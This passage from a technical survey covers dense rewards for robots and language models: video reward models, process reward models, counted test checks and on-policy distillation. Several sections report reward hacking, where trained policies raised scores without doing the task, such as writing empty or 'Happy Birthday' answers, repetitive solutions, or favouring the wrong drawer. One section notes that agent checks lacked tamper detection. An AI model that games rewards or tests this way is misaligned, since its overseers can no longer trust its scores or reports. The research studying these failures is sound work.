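where λ is a weight and the logarithm is limited to the range from −b to b. If 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures contain the step, the logarithm is log 3, or about 1.1. If the shares are the other way round, it is −1.1. A step that no successful run contains gets −b, even if no failed run contains it either, so a completely new state scores as badly as a known mistake.

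Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy optimal for this reward is also optimal for the original task, provided that the same action in the same state always has the same result. In their proof, a failed run must at some point have left the steps seen in past successes for good, or never have joined them, because keeping to those steps until the end would have led to success. Every step from then on scores −b. Any route to success from that point would score at least −b per step and also collect the task's reward, so failing can't be optimal where success is possible.

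Potential-based shaping has a stronger guarantee, because it holds even when actions have partly random results. The argument here fails when results are random, because a past success may have been luck that the robot can't repeat.

The proof also assumes that the algorithm counts visits to each state. It can't do this with camera images, so Tsao and colleagues train a network to tell steps in successful runs from steps in failed ones. They replace w⁺/w⁻ with f/(1 − f), where f is the network's estimate of the probability that a step belongs to a success. A new state no longer gets −b automatically, and its score depends on how the network extrapolates. But the algorithm adds every new run to the successes or the failures and keeps training the network. If a wrong score leads the robot into a bad state, the failed runs that follow should lower that score. This correction works like DAgger's,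 except that it needs a success signal instead of an expert's actions.

The reward sped up learning in most of the tests. For a large pretrained robot policy, it roughly halved the practice needed to reach 90% success on four simulated tasks. On a real robot arm, with a person reporting each success, it raised the success rate above 80% on all three tasks. With only the person's reports, the robot did not improve on two of them.

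The robot learned more slowly when the researchers replaced some of the failures in the network's training data with successes. A version that kept only the successes from before training, without updating them, also did worse. However, when a robot started from scratch with 200 demonstrations of a simple task, an older method that treated only the demonstrations as good examples did just as well.

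### General-purpose models on failed attempts

Success visitation matching learns a new reward for each task. A general-purpose reward model such as Robometer takes a video and a written instruction and can score tasks it was not trained on, so its errors can affect many robots.

*RoboReward* (2026) introduced video-based reward models for robots, along with a benchmark in which 22 models grade robots' attempts at tasks from 1 to 5. The largest RoboReward model had the lowest average error, at 0.67 of a grade, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini. But the RoboReward model's error was 1.39 on recordings from one two-armed robot, so a low average error doesn't guarantee accuracy on a particular robot or scene.

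A grade for the whole attempt also doesn't test whether a model detects the moment when something goes wrong. In *Robometer*, Liang and colleagues look for that moment by checking whether predicted progress is still rising over a short window. *FLORA* (2026) tested failure detection step by step. Its reward model, Flora-Rewarder, detected 53% of the steps where a robot was failing, while no comparison model detected more than 12%. Flora-Rewarder also wrongly flagged about 11% of normal steps.

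Liang, Lin and colleagues built a harder benchmark from 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks. People marked when the robot completed each part of a task and when it undid that part, for example by knocking over a shelf after putting books on it. The correct progress score falls at least once in more than half of attempts.

None of the 27 models and model versions they tested tracked these falls reliably. The first column of the table gives the correlation with elapsed time in successful attempts, a common test of progress models. The other two columns show how well each model detected when progress fell.

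| Model | Correlation with time | Falls detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.90 | 24% | 74% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward, smaller version | 0.81 | 4% | 21% |
| A clock | 1.00 | 0% | None predicted |

A reward model that ignored the video and reported only elapsed time would get a perfect score on the usual test, which uses only successful demonstrations. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) also criticizes such tests because they can't distinguish progress from elapsed time. RoboReward missed nearly all the drops in progress because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes.

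The models were better at judging whole attempts. When Liang, Lin and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, the attempt to which GPT-6.1 Sol or Flora-Rewarder gave the highest final score was the most complete one at least three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. These models are therefore useful for selecting good recordings, even though their step-by-step scores are unreliable.

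The models had particular trouble when a robot put an object in the wrong place. A dropped object is visibly a setback, but a model that doesn't take the instruction into account may score a neat placement on the wrong plate as progress. Nearly every model did worse when the decisive part of the scene wasn't visible to the camera, and none had a way to indicate that the images were insufficient to judge. Several improved with images from more cameras.

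### Training on a flawed reward model

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors affect a policy. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one instead. The researchers trained the same starting policy on several rewards and counted how often it opened each drawer.

| Reward | Opened the right drawer | Opened only the wrong drawer |
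|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Simulator's measure of completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Judged by success rate alone, Robometer and RoboReward appeared to work, and the usual accuracy test would not have revealed a problem either. In random pairs of one success and one failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but most failures involved little movement and were easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. Its training on comparisons between different tasks had evidently not taught it which drawer an instruction meant.

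The average scores explain why both outcomes became more common. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong drawers 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Luo and colleagues show that when training changes a policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Here, both successes and wrong drawers could replace the many attempts that achieved almost nothing, so training could encourage the wrong drawer even though it scored lower than success.

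This lets developers test a reward before training by running the starting policy a few hundred times, labeling the outcomes and checking whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it competes with. In a second task, stacking a red cube on a block, the test predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The test was right in all nine of the researchers' studies, seven of which they predicted before training.

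They also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its original position and renders the images again, and Robometer scores the new images. Attempts that opened only the wrong drawer now appear to have achieved nothing, and their average score falls from 0.61 to 0.19. Policies trained on the new scores opened the right drawer 31.3% of the time and only the wrong one 16.0% of the time, almost the same as with the simulator's own measure.

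The difference also appeared on a real robot. Policies trained in simulation on the original Robometer reward opened only the wrong drawer in 24% of 120 attempts, compared with 11% for policies trained on the repaired reward. A robot that trains in the real world can't use this repair, because nobody can put the other drawers back in a recorded video. The test before training is still possible there, but a person has to watch the videos and label the outcomes.

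## Scoring each step of a language model's reasoning

Success is easier to check in mathematics than in robotics. If a language model's solution ends with a number, a program can compare that number with the known answer. But the solution may run to thousands of words, and a reward for the answer alone doesn't indicate which steps were right. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, much as the video models score each stage of a robot's attempt.

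### States and steps in a written solution

Process reward models score steps, which are longer than single tokens. A step is typically a line or a paragraph, such as one line of algebra, and the state is the problem plus the steps before it.

The sparse alternative is a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied mainly on such a reward in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem the model wrote 16 solutions, and the learning algorithm, GRPO, gave each of them an advantage:

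advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes every token of a solution more likely if the solution's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one solution in 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.26. If none is correct, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would produce no correct solution in 98% of groups of 16.

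This reward works well when the starting model already succeeds fairly often. DeepSeek's model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high school math competition.

Scoring each step can help when fully correct solutions are too rare to learn from. Suppose a solution has five steps, and the model gets each one right a fifth of the time if the previous ones were right. Only one attempt in 3,125 gets all five steps right, but one in five gets the first step right. Rewarding a correct first step makes it more common, so more attempts reach the second step without an error.

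Step scores can also correct reasoning that succeeds by luck. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that a model can make a mistake in the middle of a solution and still reach the right answer. A reward for the answer alone would reinforce the mistake.

### Labels from people and from sampled continuations

Training a process reward model requires labelled steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label steps in solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label covered steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They trained the reward model only on the steps up to the first mistake.

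The researchers mostly chose to label solutions that their current reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. The model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these solutions, so the labels targeted its errors. In an experiment with smaller models, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen ones.

The finished reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, while twenty give 0.36, so a long solution needs more reliable steps to get the same score. The highest-scoring of many solutions was correct for 78.2% of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. This was clearly better than using a reward model trained only on final answers or taking the most common answer, and the lead grew with the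 number of solutions.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the type of label varied. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found little difference between the two kinds of label on easier, primary-school problems.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* reported single-attempt accuracy of 97.3% on the same 500 problems for a model trained without process rewards.

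*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labels with an automatic estimate. A program cuts a solution off after a step and has a language model finish it several times. The step's label is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer, so six out of eight would give 0.75. Training on these step scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school math problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using the reward model to choose among the trained model's solutions raised these figures to 89.1% and 43.5%.

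The share of successful continuations measures how promising a position is, which can be a poor guide to whether the last step was correct.

| Step | Correct? | Continuations that succeed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip in arithmetic that the model usually notices later | No | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| A sound but unusual start to a hard problem | Yes | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |
| A sound step in a problem the model cannot solve | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 |

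The label also depends on luck. If the true chance of success after a step is 10%, eight continuations will all fail 43% of the time. Sampling more continuations reduces this error but doesn't help with the first and third cases. When a problem is too hard for the model that writes the continuations, good and bad steps both get labels near zero. The method is therefore least informative on the hardest problems, where a reward for the final answer also fails.

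The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between labels for a step's correctness and labels for its contribution to the final answer. A developer who wants the right answer may reasonably prefer the second kind, but it is a mistake to treat such a label as a measure of whether the step itself is correct.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to train a model to check reasoning steps without step labels. The model judges each step of a solution and then the final answer, but the reward depends only on its judgment of the answer. Checking the steps carefully tends to make that judgment more accurate, so training can improve the checking too. This argument assumes that the steps determine the outcome and that the model can't judge the answer without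 examining them.

### Choosing answers and training the model

Picking the best of several finished solutions and training a model on the scores place very different demands on a reward model.

When a language model writes N solutions and a reward model picks one, any particular solution has N chances to appear. Its probability of being picked is therefore at most N times its probability of being written in a single attempt. If the reward model's training data came from the same language model, the coverage ratio is at most about N. The reward model may still choose badly, but all the solutions it chooses from are similar to its training data.

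Training has no such limit. If it doubles the probability of each of 30 tokens in a row, that passage becomes about a billion times more likely. The next round of training starts from the changed model, so the shift can continue. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes in general terms how strong optimisation pushes a model to produce text of a kind that was rare in the reward model's training data, and how superficial signs of quality dominate the score for such text.

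This helps explain why process rewards have worked better for choosing answers than for training models. Liu and colleagues conclude that process rewards often beat outcome rewards, which score whole solutions, for selecting an answer or guiding a search. Their advantage in training is less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes work better.

### DeepSeek's objections and two replies

In January 2025, DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

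- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. A line of algebra is a natural unit, but much reasoning has no such divisions.
- It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unsatisfactory, and human labelling does not scale.
- A learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

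DeepSeek found that process rewards were good at reranking finished answers, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation. It added that its failure did not prove the approach unworkable. DeepSeek did use learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, where no program can check the answer. But it introduced them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

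One remedy is to keep updating the reward model, as Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) do in PRIME. PRIME infers step scores from whether complete solutions are right, so it needs no step labels and can retrain the reward model on the policy's latest solutions throughout training. The Atari experiments used fresh human comparisons for the same purpose, whereas here a program judges the solutions. However, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, point out that such methods still depend heavily on checked answers. They help little where answers can't be checked automatically.

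Setlur and colleagues (2024) instead proposed rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success. Suppose the chance starts at 0.4, stays at 0.4 after a step that restates the problem, rises to 0.8 after a key insight and falls to 0.1 after a mistake. The three steps earn 0, 0.4 and −0.7. If the reward were the chance itself, they would earn 0.4, 0.8 and 0.1, and the model could increase its total reward by restating the problem repeatedly.

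Rewarding each step by the change in the estimated chance of success is a form of potential-based shaping without discounting. The rewards add up to the final estimate minus the first, so a wrong estimate halfway through a solution does not affect the total. An error in the final estimate does, unless a check of the actual answer replaces that estimate.

### The sum and the lowest score

Cheng and colleagues traced much of the reward hacking to the usual practice of adding up the step scores. Three steps scored 0.9 each total 2.7, while ten steps scored 0.5 each total 5, so a model can raise its return by writing more mediocre steps. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest step score instead, which is 0.9 for the short solution and 0.5 for the long one.

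The choice also affects which steps get credit. In PURE, the worst step and every step before it receive the worst step's score, and later steps receive nothing. If a solution's third step is wrong and scores lowest, for example, the first three steps all receive its score.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (wrong) | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the step | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Return with the sum | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
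| Return with the lowest score | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

When a step's return is the sum of the scores from that step onward, a wrong step can still have a positive return if a well-scored step follows it. Using the lowest of those scores instead gives a low return to the wrong step and every step before it.

To fit this into ordinary learning algorithms, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), where T is 0.1, and then add up the results as usual. The lowest score gets nearly all the weight, so the total in the example is almost exactly −0.6.

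In one study, researchers trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three versions of Qwen, an open language model, on about 8,000 problems. When they used the sum of the step rewards, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics version collapsed after about 25 steps. The reward model gave higher scores to passages that planned a solution than to passages that tried to carry it out, so the language model learned to plan without solving anything. By step 80, its average accuracy on five mathematics tests was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training.

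Training was stable for much longer with the lowest score. The table shows the average accuracy of each run's best saved version on the same five tests.

| Training signal | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Checked answers only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Lowest step score only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Lowest step score, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

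Training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on checked answers for every problem, and runs that used step scores took about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH. Adding a few checked answers to the step scores worked best for all three models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though, 4.5 of the 5 points gained over checked answers alone came from one small test, AMC23. The gains for the other two models were more evenly spread.

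Using the lowest step score as the reward delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In every run that relied on step scores alone, the share of correct answers eventually fell sharply while the process reward kept rising. In one run, this happened at around training step 270. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model gave these harmless openings a high score because it processes text from left to right and scores each step without access to any later steps. Summing the scores encourages extra steps, but using the lowest score can encourage the policy to leave steps out, because each additional step could lower the reward.

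Checking answers corrected this fault, since an empty solution is never right. But in a run that combined answer checks with process rewards at double strength, some long, highly repetitive solutions still passed the check. Training on them destroyed the policy's accuracy within five updates. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model could in principle have penalised the repetition, but its training data contained no examples of it. Treating such solutions as wrong helped little, because the policy produced forms of repetition that the detector missed.

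The reward model was good by the standards of early 2025. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, and the previous best was 56.5. But as with the robot that learned to open the wrong drawer, a good result on recorded attempts did not show how the reward would behave in training.

### Unfamiliar problems and unfamiliar solutions

Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models on more than 200 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics exams, which were too new to have been in the language model's training data. When choosing among 100 solutions per question, the process reward model picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. In chemistry, the process reward model scored 80.0%, compared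 with 68.9% and 71.7% for the other two methods, respectively, although its human labels covered only mathematics.

So a process reward can transfer to new questions. But the same language model had written the solutions, and it had not been trained to raise the score. The test changed the problems without changing the policy's behaviour, and new problems are easier for a process reward to handle than new behaviour.

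Liu and colleagues later concluded that many reward models still generalise unreliably when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. They also warned that a reward model's accuracy on labelled examples may not predict how useful it is for selection or training.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, March 2026) tested widely used open process reward models. Rewording that preserved the reasoning changed most scores by less than 0.1, so the scores did not depend only on length or phrasing. But the models did not consistently detect changes that broke the logic, and different models missed different kinds of error.

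The researchers also trained a small language model on AIME problems with process rewards as the only feedback. Its rewards rose above 0.9, while its accuracy stayed below 4%. About 43% of the gain in reward came from changes in style. AIME problems are hard for a model of that size under any reward, so the low accuracy alone proves little. The problem is that the rewards came close to their maximum even though almost all the answers were wrong.

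One family of reward models encouraged elaborate but faulty reasoning. The other, for which Tiwari and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, encouraged very short solutions that avoided mistakes by containing little of substance. These solutions resemble the empty answers under PURE, which suggests that the problem goes beyond one reward model.

### Counting passed checks

In some tasks, a program can check partial progress in place of a learned model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes process reward models, which predict whether a step is good, from programmed checks, which test whether a step meets a stated condition. Programmed checks need no labelled steps, but someone has to be able to write down the condition.

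Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, used programmed checks to train a language model with 122 billion parameters to work at a computer's command line. It might have to find the change that broke a program, repair it and show that the repair works, using hundreds of commands. At the end of an attempt, a test program reports separately on each requirement. If P checks pass, the reward is

r = P/20

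Passing 10 of 20 checks earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. Yang and colleagues based the reward on the number of checks passed rather than the proportion because they had designed harder tasks with more checks, each representing roughly the same amount of work. As a result, finishing a typical task, which has four checks, earns less than half-finishing one with twenty.

The reward they call dense arrives only once, at the end of the attempt. It reflects the degree of success but doesn't show which commands were responsible. A second network, the critic, helps identify them by predicting the final reward from each point in the attempt. If the critic predicts 0.30 at some point and the attempt earns 0.45, the next action gets an advantage of 0.15.

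Reinforcement learning started from a model trained on successful attempts. That model completed 49.4% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which the researchers kept separate from the training tasks. The best version after reinforcement learning completed 64.0%. In an earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward, a model improved only from 43.8% to 47.2%. But the two runs also differed in their training tasks, starting models and some technical methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a matched run.

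They gave partial credit because attempts at hard tasks almost never earned a reward otherwise. But most of the improvement came on tasks of medium difficulty, where success rose from 58% to 78%. On the hardest group it rose only from 30% to 33%. One reason may be that, to save time, they started more attempts than they needed and cancelled the slowest, which were disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task. Cancelled attempts earn no partial credit, and in one training step they cancelled 48 of 561.

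A check examines the files and programs that the agent leaves behind, so it doesn't extrapolate from labelled examples as a learned reward does. Like any handwritten reward, it can still be wrong in an unforeseen state if the agent finds a way to pass it without doing the job. Yang and colleagues used another language model to reject tasks with weak checks or obvious shortcuts before training. However, the checks ran on the same simulated computer that the agent controlled, with nothing to detect tampering.

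Counting checks also favours long attempts. In experiments with a smaller model, the number of commands grew out of control as the model tried to pass more tests. The larger model's command count levelled off during training, but the model still averaged 94 turns per task in the final test, up from 32 before reinforcement learning.

### Teaching what the starting model rarely does

A common view is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a language model more reliable at things it can already sometimes do. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (August 2026), Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues tested whether this limit comes from sparse rewards in particular. Their main experiment used one problem from the 2025 AIME: how many pairs of whole numbers x and y, each between −100 and 100, satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0?

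The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but both count the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. The dense reward gave partial credit for five milestones on this route:

| Milestone | Reward |
|---|---|
| Starting a valid algebraic approach | 0.05 |
| Finding how x and y are related | 0.05 |
| Applying the limits of −100 and 100 correctly | 0.10 |
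| Counting the pairs for at least one case | 0.15 |
| Subtracting the pair counted twice | 0.25 |

The correct answer earned 1, and 118, which was close, earned 0.6. Later milestones were worth more, to keep the model from completing only the easy ones. The model lost 0.3 for repeating itself without reaching the answer and 0.5 for failing to present a final answer in the required form. A separate language model with 32 billion parameters judged the milestones at the end of each attempt, so this reward also came only once per attempt.

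Clay and colleagues prepared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They left the first unchanged, trained the second to give the correct answer more often, and trained the third to avoid it. The table shows how often each solved the problem in 128 attempts.

| | Trained towards the answer | Unchanged | Trained away from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
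| After the sparse reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| After the dense reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

Partial credit made a very large difference for the unchanged model. That model also learned to combine partial solutions into valid routes other than the one the researchers had used to train the version in the first column. The dense reward added almost nothing for the model that already succeeded a quarter of the time.

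The model trained away from the answer never gave it in the final test under either reward. With the dense reward, its average score still rose to about 0.6, the most an attempt can earn without the correct answer, so it had evidently relearned most of the reasoning. But partial credit could not reinforce the last step, because presumably few or no attempts in training contained it.

Clay and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models to produce a particular film quotation. The dense reward was higher when fewer single-character changes were needed to turn the model's text into the quotation. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that initially produced the quotation 0.5% of the time did so 10.0% of the time after training with the sparse reward and 48.8% with the dense one. An 8-billion-parameter model that had not produced it in 10,000 attempts before training never produced it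 after training with either reward.

An approximate score can also reward a wrong answer almost as much as a correct one. The quotation is 68 characters long, so an attempt with one wrong letter earns about 0.985, although it counts as a failure. A version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model that already produced the quotation 14% of the time ended up producing it correctly less often with this reward than with the sparse one. An 8-billion-parameter version that started at 43% reached 100% with either reward.

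Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that is almost absent from the starting model. Their results support this for behaviour that appears in a few attempts per hundred or per thousand, but not for behaviour that never appears. The experiment also didn't require the reward to score unfamiliar problems, which is where most process reward models failed. The researchers knew the answer to the one problem they used, wrote milestones for it, and trained and tested the model on it.

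## A teacher model that scores every token

A stronger language model can score a weaker one's work on any problem, without handwritten milestones like those of Clay and colleagues or the labelled steps that a process reward model needs. In on-policy distillation, the weaker model (the student) writes an answer. The stronger model (the teacher) then processes the same text, which shows how likely the teacher was to write each token at that point. The reward for a token is

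reward = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student had a 0.4 chance of writing a token and the teacher only 0.02, the reward is log 0.02 − log 0.4 ≈ −3.0, and training makes the token less likely. If the student's chance was 0.3 and the teacher's 0.6, the reward is about 0.7. Averaged over the tokens the student might write, the reward is minus the KL divergence between the two models, so it is never above zero. The penalty that kept SPACER's simulated cars close to human driving also used KL divergence.

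### Corrections in the student's own states

The older way to distil a model is to train the student by behaviour cloning on text that the teacher generates, but this text has no examples of how to recover from mistakes that the teacher never makes. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores every token, including those that follow the student's mistakes.

*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard et al., 2023) describes this as imitation learning with an interactive expert, as in DAgger. The teacher is a more convenient expert than a person because it never has to take control and can score a whole answer in one pass. But unlike a DAgger label, which gives the right action, a reward of −3.0 shows only that the student's token was a poor choice. The paper avoids this limitation by comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities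 for every possible token.

Agarwal and colleagues trained T5 students with 77 to 800 million parameters, which is small by current standards. On summarisation, translation and arithmetic, the students improved 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as with earlier distillation methods. Before this training began, the students could already write text good enough for the teacher to give useful feedback.

*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used the reward above but also credited each token with the rewards of all later tokens. Some students learned to repeat phrases, which the teacher scored highly. The summed reward also favoured short answers and led to empty ones, presumably because the average reward per token is never positive, so each extra token tends to lower the total. *MiniLLM* reduced these problems by mixing some of the teacher's choices into the sampled text and averaging the later rewards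 instead of adding them.

### Scores and computing costs

Interest grew after October 2025, when the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *On-Policy Distillation*. The lab credited each token only with its own reward, so the student couldn't gain by choosing a token that would help later tokens score well.

The student, Qwen3-8B-Base, has 8 billion parameters. It first learned to copy a larger model's answers to 400,000 prompts and reached 60% on the 2024 AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. The lab estimated that reaching 70% by copying alone would take about 2 million prompts and 9 times as much computation, or 30 times as much if the teacher's answers had to be generated first. The lab extrapolated these figures for copying from a trend, so the savings are less certain than the scores.

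The lab was trying to reproduce a result from Qwen3's developers. Starting from a model that scored 55.0% on the same test, the developers had reached 67.6% with reinforcement learning in 17,920 GPU hours and 74.4% with on-policy distillation in 1,800.

In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the starting model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, using 50 to 100 times less computation. The lab still needed reinforcement learning to produce the teacher.

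The lab calls the reward "unhackable" because a student close to the teacher does what the teacher would probably do. This closeness is useful only in states where the teacher does the right thing. In one of the lab's examples, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher could answer the question correctly, and it gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong approach. But it did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the preceding text.

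### Letting the teacher finish the answer

A teacher's training data may contain little text like the student's mistaken openings. To test whether the teacher can recover from them, researchers cut off the student's answer partway, have the teacher finish it and check the result. *Math-Shepherd* used sampled continuations in a similar way, but to label steps rather than to test a teacher.

*Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this on five sets of competition problems, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and the untrained base version of the same model as the student. The columns show how much of the student's answer the teacher had to continue. The adapted teacher in the second row had extra training, described below.

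| Share of the student's answer kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 61.0% | 32.8% | 28.9% | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| Adapted teacher | 54.4% | 50.5% | 49.9% | 48.6% | 47.7% |
| Student | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The student's accuracy stays the same when it continues its own opening, because the result is one of its ordinary answers. The original teacher's lead over the student therefore fell from 48.5 percentage points to 9.9. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, the lead fell from 17.1 points to 6.9.

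Distillation can still work well under these conditions. It raised the first student from 12.5% to 31.5%, but the second only from 29.6% to 30.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the second teacher was barely better than its student in the states where it gave scores.

Their test doesn't show whether the teacher struggled with the student's mistakes or just with long openings. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) separates the two by splitting the student's answers into correct and incorrect ones. When the teacher continued correct answers, it succeeded at least 93% of the time, however long the opening. When it continued incorrect answers to problems it could usually solve, its success rate fell from 82% with no opening to 29% with the longest. Half of its failures then ended in the student's own wrong answer. About a third of all training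 tokens came after openings from which the teacher succeeded less than a fifth of the time.

But when the researchers asked the same teacher to list the errors in these openings, another model that had the correct answer judged 73% to 81% of the listed errors to be real. This share was about the same whether or not the teacher could continue the openings well. The teacher could often identify a mistake even though its token probabilities largely favored continuing it.

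Long answers make the problem worse. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou et al., 2026) found that a teacher became less accurate and less confident as the student's text grew, while it stayed much more confident on its own text. When a teacher spreads its probability over many tokens, its scores hardly distinguish good ones from bad. Students improved as the length limit in training rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off at around 16,000 and got worse at 39,000.

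### Useful scores on failing answers

There is also evidence that the teacher's scores help most when the student is failing. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often the student reaches the right answer after each token it might choose at a given point. It then calculates the change to the student's probabilities that would most improve its chances of answering correctly, and compares this with the change the teacher's scores would produce. The measure is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

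On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the average for a 1.7-billion-parameter student was 0.058 on incorrect answers and 0.001 on correct ones. A smaller student showed the same pattern, as did four case studies on AIME problems. All these averages are close to zero, and the values for individual tokens varied widely, so many scores pushed the student in the wrong direction.

This result is compatible with the continuation tests. Suppose that, after a mistake, the student has a 1% chance of writing "wait, that's wrong" and the teacher has a 3% chance. Writing it earns a reward of log 3, or about 1.1, so the score encourages the correction. But a student that matched the teacher perfectly would still continue with the mistake 97% of the time.

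So training on failures might help only a little, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correcting or Continuing?* that it could do harm. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student only on problems it solved at most three-quarters of the time. All eight configurations they counted ended with lower accuracy, even though distillation moved the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. When the same training program did not concentrate on failures, it raised a weaker student's accuracy on primary-school problems from 43.6% to 48.2%.

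The size of the harm is uncertain because the main test had only 30 problems and three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by 0, −6.7 and −20 points. One of the eight configurations used no teacher, so the teacher's scores can't fully explain the harm.

### Preparing the teacher

Zhang and colleagues made the adapted teacher in the table by applying DAgger's idea to the teacher. They cut the student's answers at random points and used reinforcement learning to train the teacher to reach the right answer from there. The teacher became worse at solving problems by itself but much better at continuing the student's work. Its student reached 35.3%, compared with 31.5% for the original teacher's student and 32.0% for the student of a teacher given the same amount of extra training on whole problems.

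The gains with the other two pairs of models were 3.0 and 0.8 points, and the smallest could be due to chance, because the researchers didn't repeat the training runs. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) also found that a teacher trained on students' openings continued them better, even though it solved fewer problems on its own. *Meet Students Where They Are* limits its tests to mathematics problems with checkable answers and teachers of up to 7 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how much teachers above that size need this preparation.

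CriticOPD, the method introduced in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, uses the teacher's ability to find errors instead:

1. The teacher receives the student's wrong answer and the correct result, and lists the errors.
2. The student keeps its text up to the last error and writes a new ending with the list in view.
3. The teacher scores the new ending, also with the list in view.
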